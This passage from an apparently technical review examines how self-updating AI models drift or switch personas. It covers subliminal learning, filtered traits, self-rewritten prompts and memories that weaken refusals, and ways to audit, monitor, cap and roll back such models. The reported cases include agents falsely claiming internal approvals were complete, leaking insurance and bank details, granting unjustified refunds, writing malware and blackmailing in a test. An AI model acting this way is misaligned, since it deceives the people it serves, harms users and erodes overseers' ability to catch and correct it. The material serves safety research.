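So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the guarantee does not hold, because matching the teacher's outputs no longer implies moving in the same direction in the weights. The result covers one small step and does not predict how strongly the cat trait itself will appear. It also applies to a teacher that differs only in its prompt, as here, if a small weight change would have the same effect as the prompt.

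Self-training meets the condition because the teacher and student come from the same model. If their weights are identical, a is zero and the student has nothing new to learn, which agrees with the zero average step for unfiltered samples. Subliminal learning matters once their weights differ. For example, a developer might start every round from the original weights, to stop changes from accumulating, but train them on data from the latest model. Because the two models share a starting point, the data could carry a changed trait back into the restored weights even after a filter had removed every visible sign of it.

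Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when training updated all the weights. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. The teacher's random seed, through its effect on the data, mattered much more than the seed for training the student.

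The effect also depended on the test prompt matching the training prompt. Before training, one Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about animals. It was then trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with a system prompt that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. After training, it named wolves up to 97.9 percent of the time under that prompt, but 0.9 percent of the time under Qwen's usual system prompt. With Qwen's usual prompt in both training and testing, the highest rate was 50.4 percent.

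Most of the effect remained when Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when they switched it off only there. The students had apparently learned to express the preference when a familiar cue was present, much as other fine-tuned models express conditional personas. A self-training system that uses the same system prompt in every round would keep that cue in place, and an auditor who tested it with a different prompt might miss the trait.

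### Traits that survive filtering

Evidence from larger models suggests that filtering can fail outside such artificial experiments. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini trained on example answers but not with reinforcement learning. This version showed three traits that other models did not: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Researchers had tried to remove unwanted traits by filtering the example answers, but the filtering often worked surprisingly badly.

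To find the source, Engels and Nanda compared Gemini's post-training with that of Olmo, another language model. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed these traits, but deleting the same prompts did not. The choice of teacher had less effect on negative emotion.

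One possible explanation for the difference between replacing and deleting examples is that each answer serves as evidence about the assistant's character. In the earlier example, 500 bad examples raise the probability of the careless author to 95 percent. Deleting 100 of them lowers it to 73 percent. Replacing those 100 with good examples of equal strength lowers it to 28 percent, because the good examples also offset 100 of the remaining bad ones. Engels and Nanda do not know which examples, or which features of them, carry the traits past the filter.

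Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations they consider. Another is that the filter misses very mild examples of the trait, which then grow into more obvious forms. A third is the persona selection model, in which the answers that pass the filter still indicate what kind of assistant wrote them. A better filter could catch mild examples, but it would do little against subliminal learning, which depends on the weights the teacher and student share. In an ordinary self-training loop, every answer comes from the same teacher, so a developer who wanted to replace those answers would need data from another model or from people.

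## Models that rewrite their own prompts and memories

Changes to text are easier to inspect than changes to weights. Many agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) keep their instructions and memories in ordinary files, and some can edit those files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one such system, where files including SOUL.md and MEMORY.md shape the agent's behavior.

### Six models and an empty prompt

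Stroganov gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt and repeated these steps:

1. The model reads its current prompt and a note left by the previous version.
2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It tests the draft in conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft.
4. It commits the draft as the next version, rejects it, or declares that no further change would help.

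One instruction set no goal, another asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked it to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose. Each combination of model and instruction had three runs, for a total of 54, and nearly all had a limit of 20 versions. The table shows how many of each combination's three runs ended because the model decided to stop.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Average final version |
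|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |

The two Claude models stopped in all 18 runs, and in 14 of them by the third version. They rejected about 70 percent of their own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected less than 4 percent. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still did not stop.

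Stopping early limits how far a prompt can drift, but it doesn't show that the model's values would resist change. A Claude model that makes two edits has had much less opportunity to change than a GPT-4o model that makes a hundred.

### Small additions, new wording and new characters

To compare successive prompts, Stroganov used the Jaccard overlap

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of different words in the two prompts. If each prompt has 100 different words and they share 70, the overlap is 70/130, or 0.54. The Claude models stopped too soon to provide many comparisons, but the other four differed clearly.

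| Model and instruction | Typical overlap | What changed between versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, happier or better | 0.85 to 0.99 | New passages added to a stable base |
| Grok-4, better | Above 0.9 by about version 5 | One more value added to a list |
| GPT-4o, all three | Medians of 0.43 to 0.55 | New wording, often on the same outline |
| Gemini-3 Pro, happier or better | Mostly 0.19 to 0.35 | A new persona |

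Grok-4's prompts are the closest to gradual drift. In one late edit, the model added "health literacy" to a list of values and called this a "genuine step forward". Such edits add up, and one of its prompts grew from 78 words to 212 over 18 versions. Even if the last version kept every word of the first and no word appeared twice, the two would share only 78 of 212 words, an overlap of 0.37. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one would see almost no change each time.

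In one run where Stroganov asked GPT-4o to become happier, versions 3 and 4 still included the statement that, as an AI, it did not experience emotions in the human sense. By version 10 every reference to being an AI was gone, and the last versions described finding "deep joy" in the "boundless dance of existence". The references could have disappeared one at a time or in a single edit between versions 4 and 10, so the change may have been less gradual than it looks. Grok-4 changed identity much faster in one of its happiness runs, where the first edit replaced its name with "Lumen".

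Gemini-3 Pro's prompts look most like persona switching. In one happiness run, the persona was the Gardener in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20, and the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19. Each persona criticized the one before it. The Gardener, for example, called the Weaver's tapestry dead because it could not grow. When the instruction was to become better, the personas formed a sequence instead of alternating, going from a "Strategic Thought Partner" to an "Insight Engine".

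However, a model in a two-basin landscape stays in one basin for a long time before it jumps to the other, whereas Gemini's personas usually lasted only one version. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for a happier version each round, and Gemini responded by criticising the current character and inventing another.

Word overlap is also a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Between versions 49 and 50 of the long run, GPT-4o replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic" but kept the same eight sections. Deleting "never" from "never share medical records" would leave a much higher overlap but matter far more.

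### Do the prompts have attractors?

The values of clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in the prompts from most runs of all six models, starting with the first version. None of the 134 prompts that the models wrote without a goal contained terms such as "manipulate", "overthrow" or "power-seeking".

To test whether each model returned to its own set of values, Stroganov searched the final prompts for 14 families of words, such as an honesty family that includes "honest", "truth" and "candor". The families found in two final prompts from the same model overlapped by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.48 for prompts from different models. Randomly reassigning the prompts to models gave a same-model average of about 0.49, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

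Stroganov calls this evidence for attractor states. The evidence shows that a model's runs end in similar places, but an attractor must also draw a system back after a disturbance. Each model's runs all started from the same weights and an empty prompt, and nobody pushed them away from their usual values. Five of the models were still available for another test, in which they described their values without self-editing. Each one's final prompts resembled its own description more than those of the other models, though by margins of only 0.03 to 0.17. The models may simply have written down values they already had.

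Prompt length may also affect the result. GPT-5.1 had the highest overlap between runs, at 0.77, and wrote the longest prompts, some with more than 2,000 words. A prompt that long is likely to contain most of the 14 families whatever its main values are. A better test would start some runs with a ruthless prompt and others with a kind one, then check whether they end up with the same values. Cui and Yu similarly varied the starting points of their chains of numerical estimates.

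The values also changed. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped one of four core families of words: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. Only 48 runs could have dropped any, because six stopped at version 1. The Claude models tended to lose words by shortening their prompts. One Sonnet run went from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It no longer had the words for helpfulness, although "thinking together" may express something similar. GPT-4o and Gemini lost words by replacing them, and often brought them back later.

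### From wording to behaviour

All of these measurements describe only the text of the prompts. A model can call itself the Gardener and still answer a question about taxes exactly as before, because its weights have not changed.

Stroganov's only test of behaviour suggests that many edits had little effect. For a sample of edits made under the instruction to become better, each model answered one of its own test questions once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and a preference counted only if both judgements agreed.

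GPT-4o showed no consistent preference in any of its 20 comparisons, even though the edits came from throughout a run of about a hundred versions. Grok-4 showed no preference in 12 of 20. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from its old prompt eight times and the one from its new prompt three times. Claude Opus preferred the new answer in seven of ten comparisons, mostly when the old prompt was empty.

This test measures the quality of answers, not the values behind them. About 78 percent of GPT-4o's test questions were routine requests for help, where a change in values might not show. The test also left out the original Gemini model, whose prompts changed character most, because it was no longer available. It is unknown whether the Weaver and the Gardener would give different advice about blood-pressure tablets.

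### Memories that weaken refusals

Accumulated memories can change behaviour substantially. Shao and colleagues, who found that models became less safe when self-training updated their weights, also studied agents that only add to their memory. They gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of practice on 50 ordinary software problems. The agent summarised what had worked, and the researchers put these notes into its prompt before asking it to write 160 pieces of malicious software.

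The agent refused all but one of the requests (99.4 percent) without the notes, but only 87 of them (54.4 percent) with the notes. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor wrote malware that counted as a success.

The notes came with an instruction to use them to help complete the task, and the original prompt had no such instruction. Some of the drop may come from that instruction or from the longer prompt, rather than from what the agent had learned. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9 percent. A control with the same instruction and notes on an unrelated subject would help separate these causes. Shao and colleagues tested the agent only before and after practice, so we also can't tell whether its refusals declined gradually or suddenly.

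#### One refund in a hundred rounds

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct played a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, and simulated customers rated each reply. The agent's memory recorded its actions and how well they had worked. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests.

The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that the agent learned from this one event to associate refunds with good ratings, although in an appendix they describe the preference as developing gradually.

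The format of the memory could explain such a jump. The agent's prompt listed the past success rate of each possible action. Suppose explaining the company's policy had earned a high rating in 35 of 50 rounds, or 70 percent. If the first refund also earns a high rating, refunds have a success rate of 100 percent. An agent that always picks the action with the highest rate would switch to refunds immediately, as would a simple lookup table. The jump therefore requires no change of persona. Researchers could check this explanation by deleting the record of that one refund and repeating the test. Removing the lesson would be much harder if it were in the weights.

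In a more controlled version, the researchers wrote the memories themselves and tested seven leading models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the models behaved unsafely without the memories, but the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 71.8 percent with them. In one medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked well in the past.

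### Useful rules in the wrong place

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for links between an agent's failures and its earlier edits to itself. Their agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first did ordinary tasks and could edit one part of itself: its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switched editing off and gave it tasks that tested its safety. A second agent, which had never edited itself, took the same tests.

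Many of the edits were rules that made sense for one task but were too broad for others. One agent wrote itself a rule that, when a task needed approval, it should assume the standard level of authority applied. Later, when the user asked it to tell a vendor's coordinator that a record was still pending, it claimed that internal approvals were complete. Another agent made it a permanent rule to include full insurance numbers in administrative documents. It then put such numbers, along with bank details, into a message to a friend about dinner. The user had asked for these details, so the agent's failure was complying with the request.

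Across three models, the self-editing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9 percent, and the unedited agents failed none. The self-editing agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2 percent compared with 35.7 percent. The unedited agents failed no safety tests largely because of how the researchers chose them. The researchers kept tests that the unedited agent passed, and rewrote them up to five times to find versions that the self-editing agent failed.

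A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests run during the search. The edited agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 percent, and the unedited agents failed 833, or 24 percent. This may still overstate the gap, because the search favored tests that only the edited agents would fail.

Another model judged whether an earlier edit explained each of the 316 failures. But the comparison with the unedited agent shows only the combined effect of all the edits. Das and colleagues acknowledge that testing a single edit would require two agents that differ only in that edit.

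Agents that edited their tools failed most often, in 55.8 percent of tests, compared with 38.8 percent for those that edited their standing instructions and 37.1 percent for those that edited their memory. One agent made hiding sensitive information optional in a tool when it should have been the default. Such a change could affect every later task that used the tool.

The examples look more like an accumulation of bad rules than a switch to a malicious persona. However, each sequence targeted one type of harm, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent that learns to share private data also starts to give dangerous advice, as would be expected after a persona switch.

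### When the steps happen

An agent's prompts and memories change in discrete steps because the agent saves one edit at a time, and the surrounding software often controls when it can save one. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 25 agents competing for water, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent had a fixed description of its original character and a second description that it could revise. It scored its new memories for importance and could revise the second description only when the total reached a threshold.

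With a threshold of 40, five agents revised their descriptions within 40 rounds, making their first revision at round 18.6 on average. With a threshold of 80, two did so, at round 27 on average, and with a threshold of 150, only one did, at round 35. Each setting had a single run, so the exact numbers mean little. But with this mechanism, memories that build up steadily can produce a sudden change in self-description, and its timing depends on a software setting. Ng and colleagues caution that a new self-description does not show that an agent's actions have changed.

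An abrupt edit is therefore weak evidence of persona switching. The change in behaviour could be much smaller than the change in text, as with most of GPT-4o's edits, or much larger, as may have happened with the single refund. To tell whether an edit switched the persona, a researcher would have to test the agent on many subjects just before and after it.

### Undoing a change to the text

Restoring one file may not be enough to restore the agent's behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, replaced the cautious self-description of a GPT-4.1-mini agent with a decisive one and let it collect memories from users who preferred quick, confident answers. A judge's score for decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so

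(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or about two thirds of the change remained. Tallam calls this hysteresis.

The remaining change may have little to do with the agent's history. The original agent had no memories, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of these particular memories from the effect of adding any text to the prompt. In a follow-up with two other models, Tallam used 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the self-description. After the original description was restored, 78 and 80 percent of the change remained, as measured by difference in meaning. Unrelated text should not preserve a decisive character, so much of the remaining change probably reflects the general effect of a longer prompt.

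If Tallam had also cleared the memories, the model would have received exactly the same input as at the start, and any difference in its answers would have come from random sampling. With fixed weights, an agent's history affects it only through the text and tools it still has, so resetting all of them returns it to its starting state. In the two-basin landscape, by contrast, hysteresis means that the ball stays in its new valley after the push is removed.

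A full reset also removes everything useful that the agent has learned. Summarising its history would keep more, but *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, reports that shortening the conversation history did not consistently reset changes in a model's persona. Developers can instead remove individual lines from the agent's prompt or memory and test it after each removal, which has no close equivalent for weights.

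Deleting a prompt may not remove a trait it produced if the model has already trained on text it wrote under that prompt, because subliminal learning can carry the trait into the weights.

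## Monitoring and correcting a self-updating model

A developer who does not know whether a model's values will drift or switch still has to decide how often to audit it and what to do when an audit fails. It helps in both cases to save checkpoints and compare every version with the original model. The audit schedule, the size of the correction and the importance of internal signals depend on the kind of change.

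### How often to audit

Suppose that each update has a probability of 0.001 of switching the model to a harmful persona, and that a developer audits the model every 50 updates. The chance of a switch between two audits is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 percent. The switch is about equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so a switched model makes about 25 further updates on average before an audit finds it.

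Suppose the model drifts instead. Each update moves its values 0.01 further from the original, and the developer will accept a distance of at most 1. At the first audit, the developer measures a distance of 0.5 and can predict that the model will reach the limit at update 100.

| Updates between audits | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch between audits | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| Average further updates by a switched model before an audit | 4.5 | 25 | 103 |
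| Distance drifted between audits | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Audits every 10 or 50 updates give plenty of warning of drift. No interval gives warning of a switch, because the last audit before the switch looks clean. After 20 clean audits in a row, the chance of a switch before the next audit is still 4.9 percent. Frequent audits limit how long a switched model keeps running and updating itself, but they do not make switches rarer.

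The best audit interval depends on the cost of an audit, A, and the cost of each update by a switched model, B. With m updates between audits, the average cost per update is roughly A/m + 0.001·B·m/2, which is lowest when m = √(2,000·A/B). If A and B are equal, the best interval is about 45 updates. If A is 100 times B, it is about 450.

These figures assume that an audit always detects a switched model. If each audit detects the switch only half the time, the average delay rises from 25 updates to about 75. An audit could easily miss a conditional persona if the test prompts lacked the cue that triggers it.

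The size of the correction matters too. If the developer halves the drifting model's distance from the original every 25 updates, the distance never exceeds 0.5. In the two-basin landscape, partial corrections can fail completely. A switched model moved 40 percent of the way back is still on the wrong side of the ridge and returns to the harmful persona, but moving it 60 percent of the way is enough to cross it. Wang and colleagues' quick re-alignment with a small amount of good data suggests that real corrections may sometimes be easier than in this landscape.

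### Comparing with a fixed original

A developer who compares each version only with the one before it can miss both kinds of change. The drifting model moves by 0.01 per update, which is hard to detect if the measurement has a standard error of 0.05. If a switch happens at update 30, versions 49 and 50 both have the harmful persona, so comparing them shows no difference. Comparing version 50 with the original reveals both the accumulated drift and the switch.

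*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in a loop where Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 programming, mathematics and truthfulness tasks. Its *Goal Drift Index* compares the current answers with the original ones, giving a weight of 0.38 to differences in meaning, 0.29 to the statistical distribution of answers, 0.21 to structure and 0.12 to vocabulary. The loop stopped if, for example, the index passed 0.44, an answer met none of its constraints, or quality stopped improving. The researchers measured distance from the original answers because noisy changes between successive versions can hide a long-term trend.

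The index averaged 0.335, but a low index did not guarantee truthful answers. It averaged 0.354 on the truthfulness tasks, yet the researchers counted 170 violations of their constraints, more than half of them fabrications. The index measures only how much an answer has changed, so a longer, more accurate answer could score higher than one with a single new falsehood. The loop changed only prompts, and the researchers ran no comparison without monitoring. Some of their figures also conflict. For example, they give the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5 and 91.5 percent.

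Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes testing each update before an agent adopts it. The new version must beat the current one on at least one chosen objective and score no more than a tolerance ε below a fixed reference on every protected ability. If the developer instead let each version score 0.01 below the previous one, an ability score could fall from 1 to 0 over 100 updates.

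Developers may eventually need a new reference. Lonkar requires a separate test for each replacement, with its own tolerance ρ. After K replacements, the total loss relative to the first reference is at most

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

With ε = 0.02 and three replacements at 0.01 each, the bound is 0.05. It is statistical and applies only to the abilities the developer chose to protect.

Testing also needs more samples as updates accumulate. To keep the total risk of error at 5 percent over an unlimited series of updates, Lonkar allows each later test a smaller chance of error. With two tests per update, the hundredth update needs almost three times as many samples as the first for the same precision. In simulations, the procedure accepted between 53 and 76 percent of good updates with 5,000 samples per test, and all of them with 20,000.

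The procedure includes an independent check on the judge, since an update might change an agent's style in a way that the judge overrates. In one simulation where the judge overrated updates by 0.25, the procedure accepted a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten proposed updates without the check, and in none with it. Lonkar has not tried the procedure on a real agent.

Developers can also use the original model as a reference during training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added a penalty to the training loss:

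total loss = training loss + λ·D_KL

D_KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that change. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice, this penalty reduced the misalignment rate from 19.75 to 1.58 percent.

The penalty can also block useful learning. On algebra problems with redefined operators, the model scored between 0 and 1 percent with the penalty and between 30 and 38 percent without it, but the penalty did not stop it from learning to answer questions in Faroese. Adding 5 percent safe examples worked about as well against misalignment and did not stop the model from learning the algebra. The misalignment rate with this method was 1.48 percent after the medical training. The researchers chose safe examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned one did. Most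 of these results come from single training runs.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo et al., who found that misalignment spreads after a little further training without the penalty. A self-updating model would therefore need the penalty in every round. The reference model should also stay fixed, because a penalty on distance from the previous version would let many small changes add up.

### Watching and capping activations

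Internal signals matter most if the model may switch personas, because its behaviour can look normal until shortly before the change. The toxic persona latent, for example, can rise before the misalignment score does. A developer could measure activations on a fixed set of prompts after every update, without waiting for the next full audit.

The Assistant Axis is another possible signal. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The model's position on the axis during the first answer correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the request. This is strong enough to help decide when to run an extra audit, but too weak to replace one. Updates may also change what the axis represents, so the developer would need to recompute it and check that it still distinguishes the assistant from other characters.

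The same axis can keep a model near its assistant persona while it runs. *Activation capping* replaces the activations h at a layer with

h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the cap. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the position to 5. Ordinary steering would move the activations in both cases.

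Lu and colleagues set the cap using 912,000 answers that models had given as the default assistant or in other roles. They tried several percentiles of those answers' positions along the axis, and the 25th best balanced safety and capability. This value is close to the assistant's average, so the cap probably alters many ordinary answers slightly. Capping worked best across several neighbouring layers, 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

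The researchers tested capping with 1,100 jailbreak prompts that asked the models to play harmful characters. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 percent of the time, so a 60 percent reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 percent. Because the researchers chose the cap and layers using the same tests, the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

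Capping could limit the damage from a switch to a character far from the assistant. It would do less against a model that stayed calm, methodical and assistant-like while its financial advice got worse. Capping also leaves the weights unchanged, so a harmful persona in the weights could reappear once the developer removed the cap.

The study did not test capping during training. As with Nadaf's projection, moving the weights further from the assistant would bring no benefit in training, but capping would not move them back either.

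### Making good behaviour harder to change

Developers could also try to make a model's values more resistant to change before it starts updating itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to show fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for a good response to each conversation. These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

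The trained model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered subjects including deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The model's scores on science, mathematics and programming tests did not fall.

The benefits also spread between subjects. When the 5 percent consisted only of health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 benchmarks outside health. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same multi-field conversations produced no significant gains on ten representative benchmarks, so the gains depended on the reward as well as the data. The trained model's refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, but among questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 benchmarks.

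Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the gains would last by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. They did the same to a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
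| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model learned much of the bad medical behaviour, but the harm spread less to other subjects. The researchers acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general may have caused this resistance. To isolate the effect of the beneficial traits, they would have needed to fine-tune the comparison model trained on the standard mixture.

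The results could mean that training created a deeper basin around the assistant, but starting farther from misalignment would produce a similar pattern. Suppose one model starts with log-odds of −3 for a misaligned answer and another starts at −5. If the same harmful training adds 3 to both, the first model's misalignment rate rises from 5 to 50 percent, and the second's from 0.7 to 12 percent. The second model looks far more resistant, although the log-odds rose by the same amount in both and neither has a basin.

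In the table, HealthBench scores fell almost equally, but general alignment scores fell by very different amounts. This suggests a third explanation, that reinforcement learning may have weakened the link between bad medical advice and other behaviour.

Further training on neutral data could help distinguish the first two explanations, because only a model still inside a deeper basin should move back towards its original behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe some personas as more "entrenched" than others and warn that training could entrench harmful ones too. Such entrenchment would make early mistakes harder to correct in a self-updating model.

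### Rolling back to a checkpoint

Saved versions help with both drift and switching, but the developer has to choose which one to restore. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an agent with versioned prompts and search settings, which an optimisation process typically revises every week. New versions must pass regression checks and a staged release, and the system can return to the previous version if safeguards fail. Returning to the previous version works for a sudden failure caught immediately, but after gradual drift that version is almost as far from the original as the current one.

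If a switch happened somewhere in the last 50 updates and the developer saved every checkpoint, the developer can find it in about six tests by testing the middle checkpoint, keeping the half that contains the change, and repeating. This assumes that the tests are reliable and that the model did not switch back. Gradual drift has no single checkpoint where the change happened, so to bring the model's distance down from 0.5 to 0.2, the developer must return to update 20 and lose the useful learning from the 30 updates since then.

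Switching and drift also differ in what happens after a rollback. If the switch happened by chance, the developer can continue with a new random seed, and the model has about a 95 percent chance of getting through the next 50 updates without another switch. If a biased grader caused the drift, the restored model will drift again unless the developer corrects the grader.

Rolling back a model loses less skill if the useful skills appear before the harmful behaviour. In the seven insecure-code runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had kept 93 percent of the learned skill on average. When models were trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after they had learned only about 39 percent of the task, and no safe checkpoint kept 90 percent of the skill. A checkpoint can also score as safe and still be misaligned under adversarial prompts,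 as with the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B, which then behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

Restoring an old version may not restore performance. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that rollback succeeded in 79.6 percent of attempts in robot-like agents, and that task success recovered only partly. The problems in those tests included sensor noise and delayed movements, which old software would not remove, so the figure is weak evidence about how well rollback works after a change in values.

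Rollback also cannot undo what the model did before the developer noticed the change. Lonkar therefore recommends a trial period in which each new version has limited permissions and cannot update itself. The trial period limits harm under both drift and switching. After a rollback, the developer should also discard any training data that the harmful version wrote, given the risk of subliminal learning.
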